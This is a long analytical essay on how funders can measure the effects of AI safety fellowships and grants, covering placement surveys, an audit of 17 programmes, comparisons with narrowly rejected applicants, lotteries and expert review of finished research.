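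A grant that teaches someone to do better research adds something to whichever employer hires them. A stronger CV may only move one applicant ahead of another, which adds much less to the field when displacement is common. The 2025 answers suggest that MATS improves both research skills and CVs, but alumni are not well placed to say which got them the job.

### Looking people up instead of asking them

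An evaluator can avoid the problem of unanswered surveys by searching for every participant online. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* did this for 101 former participants, and other organisations have used the same approach with varying care.

Kairos supports university groups and runs SPAR, a large remote research programme. In 2026 it raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. Kairos (2026) reported that around 80 people had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for people from all its past programmes, then staff checked each match by hand and kept only those at organisations they considered committed to the mission. Kairos calls the count conservative, and it may well be, since an automated search misses people.

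Kairos does not say how many people took part. About 10% went on to such a role if there were 800 participants, and about 3% if there were 2,500. Either could be a good result, depending on what share of similar people get such a role on their own.

Kairos also claims to have been the main route into AI safety for a very large fraction of the 80. It points out that it works with people at an early stage, that many had taken part in no other organisation's programmes, and that it surveys participants before and after. The first two points are weaker than they sound, because someone with no other programme on record may still have spent years reading about AI risk. In Coefficient Giving's survey, 11% of respondents named Yudkowsky's writing among their top influences. Kairos's surveys are again self-reports, and it has not given their results.

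According to the audit's author, Kairos raised its $50 million on the basis of this retrospective, which Kairos calls "shallow". Kairos did not say that in its announcement. Coefficient Giving may have investigated the programmes in more depth, as it reportedly did with MATS.

Comparisons of people before and after a programme are especially unreliable now, because interest in AI safety is rising quickly for other reasons. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos reports that many applicants mention recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the Hugging Face incident. It also estimates that its most promising participants now start doing useful work after about 5 to 9 months, rather than the 1 to 3 years it used to expect, and thinks this is mainly because people feel more urgency. That makes it more worthwhile to support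 people early in their careers. But someone persuaded by the news to leave university for AI safety might well have done so without a workshop, so the faster moves aren't evidence that the programmes have become more effective.

BlueDot Impact kept a better record of who was already in the field when it reviewed its 2022 course on AI alignment, which had 342 participants and cost about £440 per participant. *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* estimates from application forms that only 18 participants, or 5%, already worked on AI safety. Staff later checked each person's LinkedIn page, website and posts for signs of such work. Recording the starting point stops a programme from claiming credit for people who were already in the field, but not for people who were already moving towards it. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's courses, made the point in 2024 that people take a course because they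 are already interested, so the organisers never learn which later steps the course caused.

BlueDot offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants, about three quarters. MATS offered places to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, or about 5%. Participants in both programmes chose to apply, but MATS also picked the applicants it thought strongest, so more of its alumni's later success is likely due to who they were before the programme. Differences between the two programmes' placement rates would therefore mostly reflect whom they admitted.

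### A dataset covering nine fellowships

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. About 80% appeared to be working in AI safety. When readers were surprised that the figure was so high, he explained that he had worked quickly, without a formal definition, and considered it a rough indication.

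Clay found only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who went back to an ordinary software job may not bother to list a three-month fellowship in AI safety, so 80% is probably too high. Clay was somewhat reassured that MATS reports a similar figure for its alumni, but a third of his profiles come from MATS, so the two figures are not independent.

The dataset is more informative about how the programmes overlap. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards. The share who did another afterwards was 20.2% for ERA and 6.9% for MATS. Clay thought it inefficient for so many people to need a second fellowship. A reader replied that some people may take six months to change career instead of three, which seems reasonable. Because of the overlap, a funder who adds up the programmes' placement figures will overstate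 how many people entered the field.

### What the audit found

The audit covered 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows programme. Its author, who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of them, used AI to find the claims each programme had published and checked every figure on the programme's own pages. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had decided how to measure success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two explained the limits of their headline figure, and one published a cost per outcome that included all the programme's costs.

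Some of the highest placement rates appeared in sources that gave the least detail about them. LASR Labs wrote in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship reported 70% in an appeal for donations, but did give the counts (58 of 83). BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, states that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define "impactful" or say how many graduates it counted. MATS and ARENA, which do publish reports, gave lower figures and discussed their limits.

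The audit covers only what the programmes have published, so it leaves out evidence such as Coefficient Giving's private investigations of MATS. BlueDot's review of its 2022 course gives the number of participants, the method and the cost per student, so the organisation has been more careful in the past than its current headline suggests. But donors and applicants have only the published evidence, and its lack of any comparison group is a real weakness. Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on asking its own participants.

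ML4Good was not among the 17. It says the assessment it released in response to the audit includes the survey's response rate, an attempt to estimate results for people who did not answer, a full cost per outcome, and outcome measures that staff chose before sending the survey. The assessment has no comparison group, which ML4Good says it will try to add for its next cohort. A typical ML4Good camp costs about €30,000 for around 20 participants, or about €1,500 each. At that price, the camps would not need to change many careers to be worthwhile. If one participant in twenty entered the field because of the camp, the cost would be about €30,000 per new entrant.

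Coefficient Giving has noticed that the organisations applying for its career grants track their results in very different ways, and says it is considering a project to set clearer standards. It funds many of these programmes, so it could require all of them to report the same few numbers. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and job applicants, which it hopes will also help organisations track the effects of their programmes. People can see their profiles and opt out at any time, so those who leave the field may be the most likely to disappear from the records.

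### How the programmes reply

A leader at MATS objected that the audit addressed the wrong question. He wrote that MATS mainly wants to speed able people into AI safety careers, not to be the reason every one of them gets hired. He also argued that the strongest applicants would take a full-time job at Redwood, METR or the UK's AI Security Institute if they were offered one, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious, so their choice of MATS shows that they had no better option at the time.

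That is a good argument, but it shows only that they lacked a better offer that month. They might have had one six months later, as we would expect if the programme speeds people up. Such a programme also needs a measure of success other than the placement rate, which is what most programmes advertise. Suppose a fellowship's only effect is that people who would have entered the field anyway enter a year earlier. If 80% would have entered eventually, 80% still do, and after a few years the placement rate is the same as it would have been without the fellowship. A programme could therefore fully achieve what MATS says it is for without changing that rate.

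In the 2024 survey, about 10% of MATS alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These are self-reports too, but a funder could compare them with the dates when people started their first safety job. The audit's author agreed that the time to a first role was a good outcome to measure.

Another reply is that selection itself helps employers. Hiring managers can treat a place on a competitive fellowship as a sign of ability, much as they treat a degree from a famous university. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 110 hours, and a manager who can start with a list of recent fellows saves much of that time. The audit's author accepted this too, and suggested asking employers what they would otherwise have spent on finding the same person.

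Training programs save employers work in screening candidates, but how much depends on how well the programs select people. In three cohorts, MATS found that an online coding test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors later rated them. That may be partly because almost everyone admitted had done well on the test. A mentor's opinion after three months of working with someone is probably a much better signal than admission. If screening were the main benefit, a funder could get it for much less money through a shared test and a shortlist, without months of stipends and office space.

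Other defenders pointed out that the programmes reach some people who would never have considered the field, introduce people who go on to found organisations together, and can keep a lawyer or manager from defaulting to technical research that suits them less. Each of these effects could matter more than getting someone a job slightly sooner. A placement rate can't distinguish between them, and the programmes have published little evidence of how often they happen.

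The MATS leader also said that the programme's most important results, such as new organisations, leading roles and field-defining research, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. He thinks that is a long time to wait because he expects very advanced AI within a few years. Publication figures from the 2025 survey support his point about delay, but delay is a reason to start tracking results early. Everyone who finished MATS in 2024 or before is already past 18 months, so a review of those cohorts could start now without slowing anyone's training.

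### What a headcount leaves out

A count of placements treats them all as equal, as a success rate does with grants. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes has the rough impression that the best three people in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If he is right, a cohort in which only those three stayed in the field would often have more impact than one in which only the other 12 did, although its placement rate would be 20% instead of 80%.

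Some careers may also do harm. Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 fellows (4.5%) worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, where they may be helping to build more powerful models. One commenter on the Kairos grant announcement worried that even safety researchers might let companies move faster. He imagined that AI progress needs one safety researcher for every nine people making models more capable, and that the better-paid capabilities work has plenty of applicants. A shortage of safety researchers would then limit progress, and training more of them would remove that limit. The organiser of a university group replied that safety research is so neglected that training one person for safety and one for capabilities would still be worthwhile. Both arguments depend on what limits progress, which placement figures don't measure.

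Counts also miss people who leave. In a recent survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. Even so, if a similar share of new entrants were thinking of leaving, their training would be worth much less.

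Suppose two programmes each place 100 people. If the first group loses 10% of its remaining members each year, it will do about 410 years of work over five years. If the second loses 30%, it will do about 277, roughly a third less. Both programmes would report 100 placements in the first year.

A programme can even push out someone who was already contributing. One participant in the 2026 Generator Residency, which Kairos runs with the research centre Constellation, arrived with good connections in AI safety and was fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in it. According to another resident, this person burned out quickly, moved back towards a conventional career and gave up some of their earlier AI safety work. This is a single second-hand story, and the same thing might have happened to them elsewhere. But most programmes would record such a person simply as having completed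 the programme.

Programmes could learn how often this happens by looking up the same people every year and asking those who left why. Clay suggests his dataset could already show how many fellows are still in AI safety one, two and three years after their fellowship, and he has offered to share it with organisations that want to find out.

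## Could rejected applicants show what a grant changed?

Most AI safety training programmes turn away far more people than they admit. They score applicants and still have contact details for those they rejected, some of whom came within a point or two of a place. If these people resemble those who only just got in, their later careers show roughly what the lowest-scoring fellows would have done without the programme. Researchers who study science funding have used this comparison, called regression discontinuity, for years, and the specialist who audited 17 training programmes in 2026 wants it used in AI safety too.

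### How a cutoff can stand in for an experiment

Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Eighteen months later, an evaluator looks up how many people in each band work full-time on AI safety. These figures are invented:

| Score | Decision | Working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | Rejected | 27% |
| 60–64 | Rejected | 32% |
| 65–69 | Rejected | 37% |
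| 70–74 | Admitted | 52% |
| 75–79 | Admitted | 57% |
| 80–84 | Admitted | 62% |

If each band holds the same number of people, 57% of those admitted and 32% of those rejected work on AI safety, a gap of 25 percentage points. But within each group, the share also rises by about one percentage point for each point of score, so the programme cannot have caused the whole gap. Comparing only the two bands next to the cutoff reduces the gap to 15 percentage points. Those bands still differ by five points of score, so the evaluator fits one line through the rejected bands and another through the admitted bands, then compares the two lines at the cutoff score of 70. The line for rejected applicants gives 40% there and the line for admitted applicants gives 50%, so the estimated effect of the programme is 10 percentage points.

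In practice the evaluator estimates the jump with a regression:

outcome = a + b × (score − cutoff) + jump × (1 if admitted, 0 if not)

The regression uses only people within a chosen distance of the cutoff, and the slope b can differ on the two sides. People within a shorter distance are more alike, but there are fewer of them to compare.

The method works if, without the programme, outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. This assumption fails if something else changes at the same score, for example if everyone above 70 also gets an invitation to a conference. It also fails if a reviewer who likes a candidate on 69 raises her to 71, because the people just above the cutoff then include reviewers' favourites. Such favours tend to leave too few people just below the cutoff and too many just above it, so evaluators test for a break in the number of applicants there. *Early-career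 setback and future career impact* (2019), on applicants to the US National Institutes of Health, reports a break of −0.11 with a standard error of 0.076, too small to distinguish from zero. Evaluators can also check whether applicants just above and below the cutoff had similar records before they applied.

Few programmes follow a cutoff perfectly. Some people decline their place, and others get in from a waiting list. The evaluator then divides one jump by another:

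effect of taking part = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share who took part

If 90% of people just above the line take part and 10% of those just below it do, an 8-point jump in the outcome implies an effect of 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points.

That estimate applies only to applicants near the cutoff, who could have been either accepted or rejected. It can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist, because the effect on the strongest applicants may be quite different.

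### What near misses show in science funding

The Dutch research council gives Veni grants of €250,000 to the highest-scoring applicants among recent PhD graduates. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
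| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later research money than the narrow losers, not counting the Veni grant itself. Applicants at neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the order did not differ in this way, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap. The grants changed who kept competing for funding and who became a full professor, but publications, citations and the h-index (a combined measure of the two) did not jump at the cutoff.

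Part of the gap arose because the losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Only 40% of them applied, and a quarter of those won one. If they had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded a quarter of the time, about 15% would have won instead of 10%. The other 11 points of the gap came from the winners' higher success rate. The earlier grant may have impressed reviewers or given winners time to write better proposals.

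A place at MATS could similarly help someone get a job without improving their research. An evaluator who looked only at jobs would then call the programme a success, even though a comparison of papers would show no effect.

The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Another team repeated the comparison with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Across all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers later won a further grant. Among those closest to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. This result is less certain than the Dutch one because most of these funders do not follow a strict cutoff, so the team had to estimate where each line lay. Even so, most of the 11-point gap among all applicants seems to exist because the winners were stronger to begin with. A training programme that compared its alumni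 with everyone it rejected would probably overestimate its effect for the same reason.

American estimates of the effect on output are also small. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. An earlier version of the paper also covers postdoctoral fellowships, which are closer to the stipends that AI safety funders pay. These also led to about one extra publication, but that was an increase of roughly 20% because people at that stage publish less. In the UK, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that an award had no detectable effect on medical researchers' publications or citations but a clear effect on their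 later research income. That study reweighted the unsuccessful applicants to resemble the successful ones instead of using a cutoff, so its results depend more on having recorded every relevant difference between the two groups.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* seems to point the other way. Among researchers who stayed active, those who narrowly missed an NIH grant published 3.6 more "hit" papers over the following ten years than those who narrowly won one. The paper attributes this to the setback itself, but the rejected applicants who stayed active may not be typical of all those rejected.

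Suppose 100 people just win a grant and 100 just miss. In each group, half write papers that average 10 citations and half write papers that average 20. If all the winners carry on but only the stronger half of the rejected applicants do, the remaining rejected applicants average 20 citations and the winners 15, even though rejection improved nobody's work. The team that studied six funders found a pattern that fits this explanation. Rejected applicants who applied again had more citations than winners who applied again, but the difference disappeared when the team counted all the original applicants. An evaluator of an AI safety programme should therefore follow every near miss, including those who left the field.

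### Why results among funded grants mislead

An easier method, which researchers have used many times, is to leave out the rejected applicants and check whether the grants with the best scores turned out best. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, looked at 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20% and found that the scores distinguished poorly between productive and unproductive grants. A funder could easily conclude from this that its reviewers' scores are worthless.

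Rejected applicants may not be comparable to funded ones. If a funder supports only the best 5% of applications, it sees results only for applications with very similar scores. Suppose the correlation between score and later result would be 0.5 among all applicants. If scores and results follow a bell curve, the correlation within the best 5% is only about 0.2. Reviewers could therefore be good at rejecting hopeless applications, and a study of funded grants could not detect it. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) adds that funders do not choose at random when they make an award below the funding line, and that they often renegotiate a project after review.

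MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* shows that what applicants submitted explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. Because these fellows had already passed a severe selection, the figures understate how much applications reveal about the whole pool, but they are more relevant to people near the cutoff. MATS concludes that fine ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork", which supports treating the last few people admitted and the first few rejected as alike.

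Funders occasionally support applications they would normally reject. When an American stimulus law temporarily raised the budget of the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, the institute funded 165 research grants below its usual line alongside 458 above it. Wang reports that the 165 were shorter and had smaller budgets, but that the difference in citation impact per million dollars was not statistically significant. This suggests that the institute could have spent more without a large fall in quality, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good. Because both groups received money, the comparison can't show what funding changed. That would require finding out what happened to similar applicants who got none.

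Wang's own study uses a setting where outcomes exist for rejected work. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and authors often publish the rejected papers elsewhere. Wang took 10,625 rejected papers and compared rules for accepting a few more of them, to see which rule would have picked the papers that later collected the most citations. He was testing the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. A Danish foundation has used a version of it since 2017.

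When the extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted that year, papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations, on average, than papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Choosing by one reviewer's enthusiasm did about as well as choosing at random. This weakens the case for the LTFF's approach, which leans towards projects that one manager loves. But Wang measured average citation percentile, which cannot go above 100 however important a paper becomes, so a fund hoping for a few enormous successes could accept his result and still defend its rule. He could also confirm later citations for only about 70% of the eligible papers.

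In the study, average scores also distinguished better from worse papers among the rejected, so an evaluator cannot treat all rejected applicants as equivalent. Any comparison has to stay close to the cutoff or adjust for the score.

### The proposal for AI safety programmes

The audit suggests that programmes start with the scores they already hold from a past round and look up the applicants just above and just below the acceptance cutoff. The main outcome would be whether each person was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and the secondary outcome would be whether they had published. Both can usually be checked on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, without a survey. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* showed that one person can work through more than 600 profiles by hand. But rejected applicants do not list their rejections, so an evaluator needs the programme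 to supply their names.

To support the assumption that applicants near the line are alike, she cites an appendix to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. In it, an anonymous senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale, both for how promising they had seemed when they were new to the field and for how promising they seemed at the time of writing. The average change was 0.05, so the first impressions were not biased up or down, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now seemed most promising had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

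This is weak evidence. The researcher was recalling first impressions years later, after looking people up online, and said not to take the numbers too seriously. Most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8. The correlation between first and later ratings would be roughly 0.25 if their standard deviation was about 1.1 at both times, and nearer 0.6 if it was 1.5. The ratings also came from single meetings, while a programme may have a work test and references. Australian data support the assumption better. Wang reports that researchers there estimated that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed funding if the funder had picked different reviewers.

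### How many people the study would need

If 50% of fellows and 40% of near misses end up in AI safety, an evaluator needs enough people to tell that gap from luck. The usual requirement is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level. The number needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. With 0.5 and 0.4, n = 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people in each group. With 30 people in each group, an evaluator could reliably detect only a gap of about 34 percentage points or more, such as 74% against 40%. Few fellowships can have an effect that large, since many applicants would enter the field anyway.

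Fitting lines through the scores requires even more people, because a person's score and whether they were admitted are so closely related that the regression has trouble separating their effects. If scores are spread evenly around the cutoff, the regression needs about four times as many people for the same precision, or around 1,540 on each side. An evaluator who is confident that scores near the cutoff are mostly noise can skip the lines, but anyone who disagrees about the noise will doubt the result.

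LASR takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30. Even MATS, with about 120, would have only a few dozen people close to its admission cutoff, so programmes would have to pool their data. The evaluator would compare each cohort's fellows with the same cohort's near misses, then average the gaps across cohorts. If 17 programmes each ran two cohorts a year and had 20 people on each side of the cutoff, one year would supply 680 people per group. A simple comparison could detect a gap of about 7.5 points, while one with fitted lines could detect a gap of about 15 points.

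A pooled result describes only the average programme. If half of the programmes add 20 points and half add nothing, the pooled figure is 10, and a funder deciding whether to renew one of them learns little about that programme. Pooling several years of data from a few large programmes might be more useful than pooling one year from all of them.

Another commenter on the audit worried that a small study would find no significant effect and that people would conclude the programmes do not work. The evaluator can reduce this risk by reporting the range. With 30 people per group and shares of 50% and 40%, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −15 to +35 points, which is compatible with a harmful programme and with an excellent one. Cheap programmes are harder to evaluate, because even a 5-point effect could easily justify a camp that costs €1,500 a person. Detecting a gap between 50% and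 45% would take about 1,560 people per group, even without fitted lines.

### Whether the programmes have usable cutoffs

A regression discontinuity needs a cutoff, but MATS has no single cutoff that decides who gets in. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, software graded the applications for the summer 2026 cohort, and in the main technical track about the top 600 by overall score went through to the final stage. Those applicants then chose mentors, and each mentor's team ranked its own applicants. MATS offered places to some applicants and put another 63 on a waiting list.

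The cut at 600 is almost useless for measuring what the fellowship changed, because mentors hardly ever ranked anyone from the bottom tenths of the final stage. Suppose 2% of people just above the cut got a place and nobody below it did. If the fellowship raised people's chances of a safety career by 20 percentage points, the two groups would differ by only 0.4 points, which is too small to detect.

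The waiting list is more promising. An evaluator could compare each mentor's lowest-ranked applicants who got offers with the same mentor's highest-ranked applicants who didn't. With 63 people in each group, one cohort could reveal a gap of about 25 percentage points. Some people on the list will have got places later, which the evaluator can correct for by dividing the gap in outcomes by the difference in participation between the groups. But mentors may rank someone higher because the person's interests fit an existing project. That fit could itself help the person find a job, so even applicants with adjacent ranks could differ in their job prospects.

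Older cohorts are harder to use because each mentor's team reviewed its own applicants until this year. Some programmes may not have recorded who came close to acceptance, since many organisations treat all rejected applicants alike, as *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants* complains.

A leader at MATS objected to experimenting with admissions because mentors volunteer their time and will work only with people they have chosen. The audit's author replied that a study of past rounds would not require mentors to take anyone. That answers the objection, but it would still be hard to find comparable people after mentors have chosen.

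Someone who has rated applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes said that some programmes use a quality bar instead of a quota. They might receive 100 applications and find only 15 good enough, despite having room for 25. The cutoff is then not arbitrary, contrary to the audit. But the method only requires that applicants just above and below the cutoff are otherwise similar, and the commenter agreed that the 15th and 16th candidates usually are. A bar set in advance may even be better than a quota, because staff cannot move it to let in a favourite. They can still raise a favourite's score above it, so it matters to test for a break in the number of applicants at the bar.

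Scores may also change meaning over time. Comparing people only within a cohort avoids treating a 70 from one year as equal to a 70 from the next. Reviewers may also disagree within a round. A commenter with experience of technical hiring described a failed recruitment round in which the final scores had hidden panel members' different ideas of a strong candidate. He suggested comparing two reviewers' scores for the same application and asking reviewers to write down separately what they were looking for. This kind of inconsistency harms selection more than it harms the evaluation, because random errors by reviewers make the people on either side of the funding line more alike.

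### The people the comparison leaves out

The ML4Good rater had a more serious objection. If a few people account for most of a cohort's impact, a study of the 15th and 16th candidates misses most of that impact. The audit's author replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to find a safety job without help, so the programme may make the most difference to applicants near the cutoff.

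A near-miss study could find a small effect for a programme that is well worth its money, because it measures only applicants near the cutoff. Suppose a fellowship raises a marginal applicant's chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points and a star's by only 5, but the star's career is worth ten times as much. If the marginal applicant's career is worth 1 unit, the fellowship adds 0.2 units through the marginal applicant and 0.5 through the star.

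A study of applicants near the cutoff will mostly miss the stars if programmes can recognise them when they apply. The ML4Good rater thinks programmes mostly can, and could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted turning out to be in the top tenth. But the senior researcher with 60 ratings missed both of the best people. If stars are hard to spot, the study will include some of them, but so few that one or two people could swing the result.

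Displacement creates an error in the other direction. Suppose 30 fellows and 30 near misses compete for the same 30 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would have taken 15, but with it the fellows take 18 and the near misses 12. The evaluator finds 60% of fellows and 40% of near misses in safety jobs and reports an effect of 20 points, though the fellowship added no workers to the field. Only employers could tell the evaluator whom they would have hired instead.

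### Consent, honesty and time

Applicants gave programmes their details only to apply for a place, so the audit's author would ask past applicants for permission to study their careers, or have the programme document why its interest in the research outweighs the intrusion. In either case she would remove names before the analysis and publish nothing about individuals. For future rounds, a consent tick box on the application form would be enough.

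Asking rejected applicants for permission now could bias the comparison, because those who have left the field are probably the least likely to reply. One commenter suggested paying them $50 each to complete a survey, which would cost about $20,000 for 400 people. That is little compared with the programmes' budgets, but not everyone would respond.

Another commenter distrusted any study of old data, since a programme could analyse its records privately and publish only flattering results. The audit's author recommended that programmes publish their definitions and analysis plan before anyone sees the data, and that whoever looks up applicants' careers should not know who was admitted. A funder could make this safer still by requiring publication whatever the result.

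The MATS leader's main worry was that very advanced AI may be only a few years away, so choosing even slightly weaker fellows for the best mentors could do serious harm. This is a strong argument against experimenting on a current cohort, but not against studying earlier ones. A $100,000 study would equal 0.2% of the $50 million that Kairos raised this year.

An evaluator could also compare how soon fellows and near misses start their first safety job, which would test MATS's claim to speed people up. If fellows typically start work after 8 months and near misses after 14, the programme has saved about six months for each fellow near the cutoff. The evaluator must count people who never start, because leaving them out would make the group with more of them look faster than it was.

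### Drawing lots

A funder could avoid arguments about who is comparable by choosing some people at random. A programme with 120 places could give 80 to its highest-ranked applicants and draw lots for the other 40 among the next 80. Nobody far below the line would get in, and the 40 winners and 40 losers would differ at the start only by chance, so the comparison wouldn't need fitted lines. With 40 people per group in each cohort, the programme would need about ten cohorts to reach 385 per group, so pooling would make sense even with lotteries.

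Some science funders already do something like this. The Health Research Council of New Zealand draws lots in one scheme after reviewers remove the weak applications, and applicants favour the practice by about two to one, according to Wang. In surveys, most scientists reject a purely random draw but accept one after review. Researchers who studied Swiss proposals also recommend a lottery among those too close to the funding line for reviewers to separate. Wang found that average scores beat a lottery among rejected ICLR papers, but he drew from all rejected papers and not only those near the line, which is a reason to keep the draw narrow.

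Readers of the audit disagreed about whether such a trial would be fair to applicants. One thought it harsh that a top-ranked applicant could lose a place by chance. Others replied that the ranking among good applicants is largely noise, and that a programme can explain the rules before anyone applies. Under the design above, the strongest 80 could not lose a place by chance. A gentler alternative is to assign people at random to one of two programmes, but that would show which programme works better, not whether either is better than no programme.

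One suggestion was to give losers a certificate stating that they had reached the final group, which would be kind and would also change what the trial measures. A fellowship may help people partly because employers take admission as a sign of talent, much as reviewers may have done with Dutch grant winners. Without certificates, the trial would measure any such advantage over equally able losers together with the effects of the training, the mentor and the contacts. Giving losers a similar sign of talent would mean the trial mainly measured those other effects. A funder trying to build up the field should mostly care about the training, so certificates would make the trial more useful to it.

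### What rejected applicants do next

Applicants who narrowly miss out rarely go without help. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of MATS applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. As the number of programmes rises, someone whom MATS rejects may soon join another one. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a reply to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. That drop probably pushes more able people towards other programmes.

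A near-miss study therefore measures the difference between MATS and the applicant's next best option. That is the right figure for a donor who supports only MATS, but Coefficient Giving also funds many of the alternatives. If a person rejected by MATS gets the same benefit from another of its grantees, the study will show that MATS had no effect on that person, even though Coefficient Giving's spending as a whole may have had a large one. To measure that larger effect, an evaluator would need to compare the fellows with people whom every programme had rejected, and those people are likely to differ from the fellows in more than luck.

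The same uncertainty applies to ordinary grants. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that NIH grants added little because rejected researchers found money elsewhere. But in the Netherlands, many applicants who narrowly missed out stopped applying. AI safety could resemble either case, because some rejected applicants have no other likely funder, while others would do the work unpaid in the evenings.

A fund can find out by asking the people it narrowly rejected whether they did the project anyway, when, and who paid. The LTFF is well placed to try this because its managers used to score applications. If 80 of the grants it made between January 2022 and April 2023 were close to its funding threshold, and it could trace 80 applicants it narrowly rejected, it could detect a gap of about 22 percentage points in the share of projects that went ahead. It could also compare some of the applicants it rejected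 in 2023 with those who won grants with similar scores before it raised its standard, although the collapse of other funding around that time would make the results harder to interpret. Both comparisons need the scores of rejected applicants, which somebody would have to keep after the fund closes.

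## How can a funder judge research that appears as forum posts and reports?

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection can show whether a programme led people to publish more, but not whether the work was good. Most forum posts have no referee's report, and many have no citations. Ruby (2024) argues in *How do we know that "good research" is good?* that the best evidence of good research is that it works, but that people trying to align superintelligent AI cannot use this test. Nobody has a superintelligent system to try their ideas on, so funders have to rely on other researchers' opinions of the work.

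### Asking experts to read the finished work

In an expert re-reading, the evaluator sends some of a grantee's finished work to experts who had no part in the grant, ideally without saying who funded it. Each expert scores the work alone against written questions before discussing it with the others.

The Unjournal uses much of this method on research that no journal has refereed. It pays experts to rate working papers in economics and social science on seven percentile scales, with a 90% interval for each rating, and to write a critique. It publishes all of this and does not accept or reject papers. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 57 evaluations, 16 drew a formal reply from the authors and at least five led to substantial revisions.

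AI safety has one well-documented case. In 2016 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's mathematical work on how an ideal AI agent should reason did not fit neatly into any academic field. MIRI picked five recent results, favouring work by newer staff, as the funder had asked. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, mostly computer science professors, assessed them. One programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day.

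The outside reviews helped the funder judge how much progress MIRI had made. The advisers also considered whether the topics mattered for reducing risk, and a professor can check a proof without having a view on that. Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, though they found one paper impressive and disagreed about another. The advisers compared the total output to what a clever but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The funder had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000.

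MIRI had expected poor reviews, giving only an 8% chance that outside reviewers would consider one of the papers good on its own, and 20% for another. It argued that people with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, the funder learned little from the reviews. MIRI had an obvious interest in this argument, but it predicted the poor reception before the reviews. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most positive, either because he understood the work better or because he was already sympathetic to it. The funder published anonymised reviews of the finished papers, and *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) gives MIRI's reply, so outsiders can read both sides.

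The exercise was expensive. If each of the 17 or so reviews took a day, it took about 290 hours in total, including the officer's 100 hours and the meeting. At $100 an hour, it cost about $29,000.

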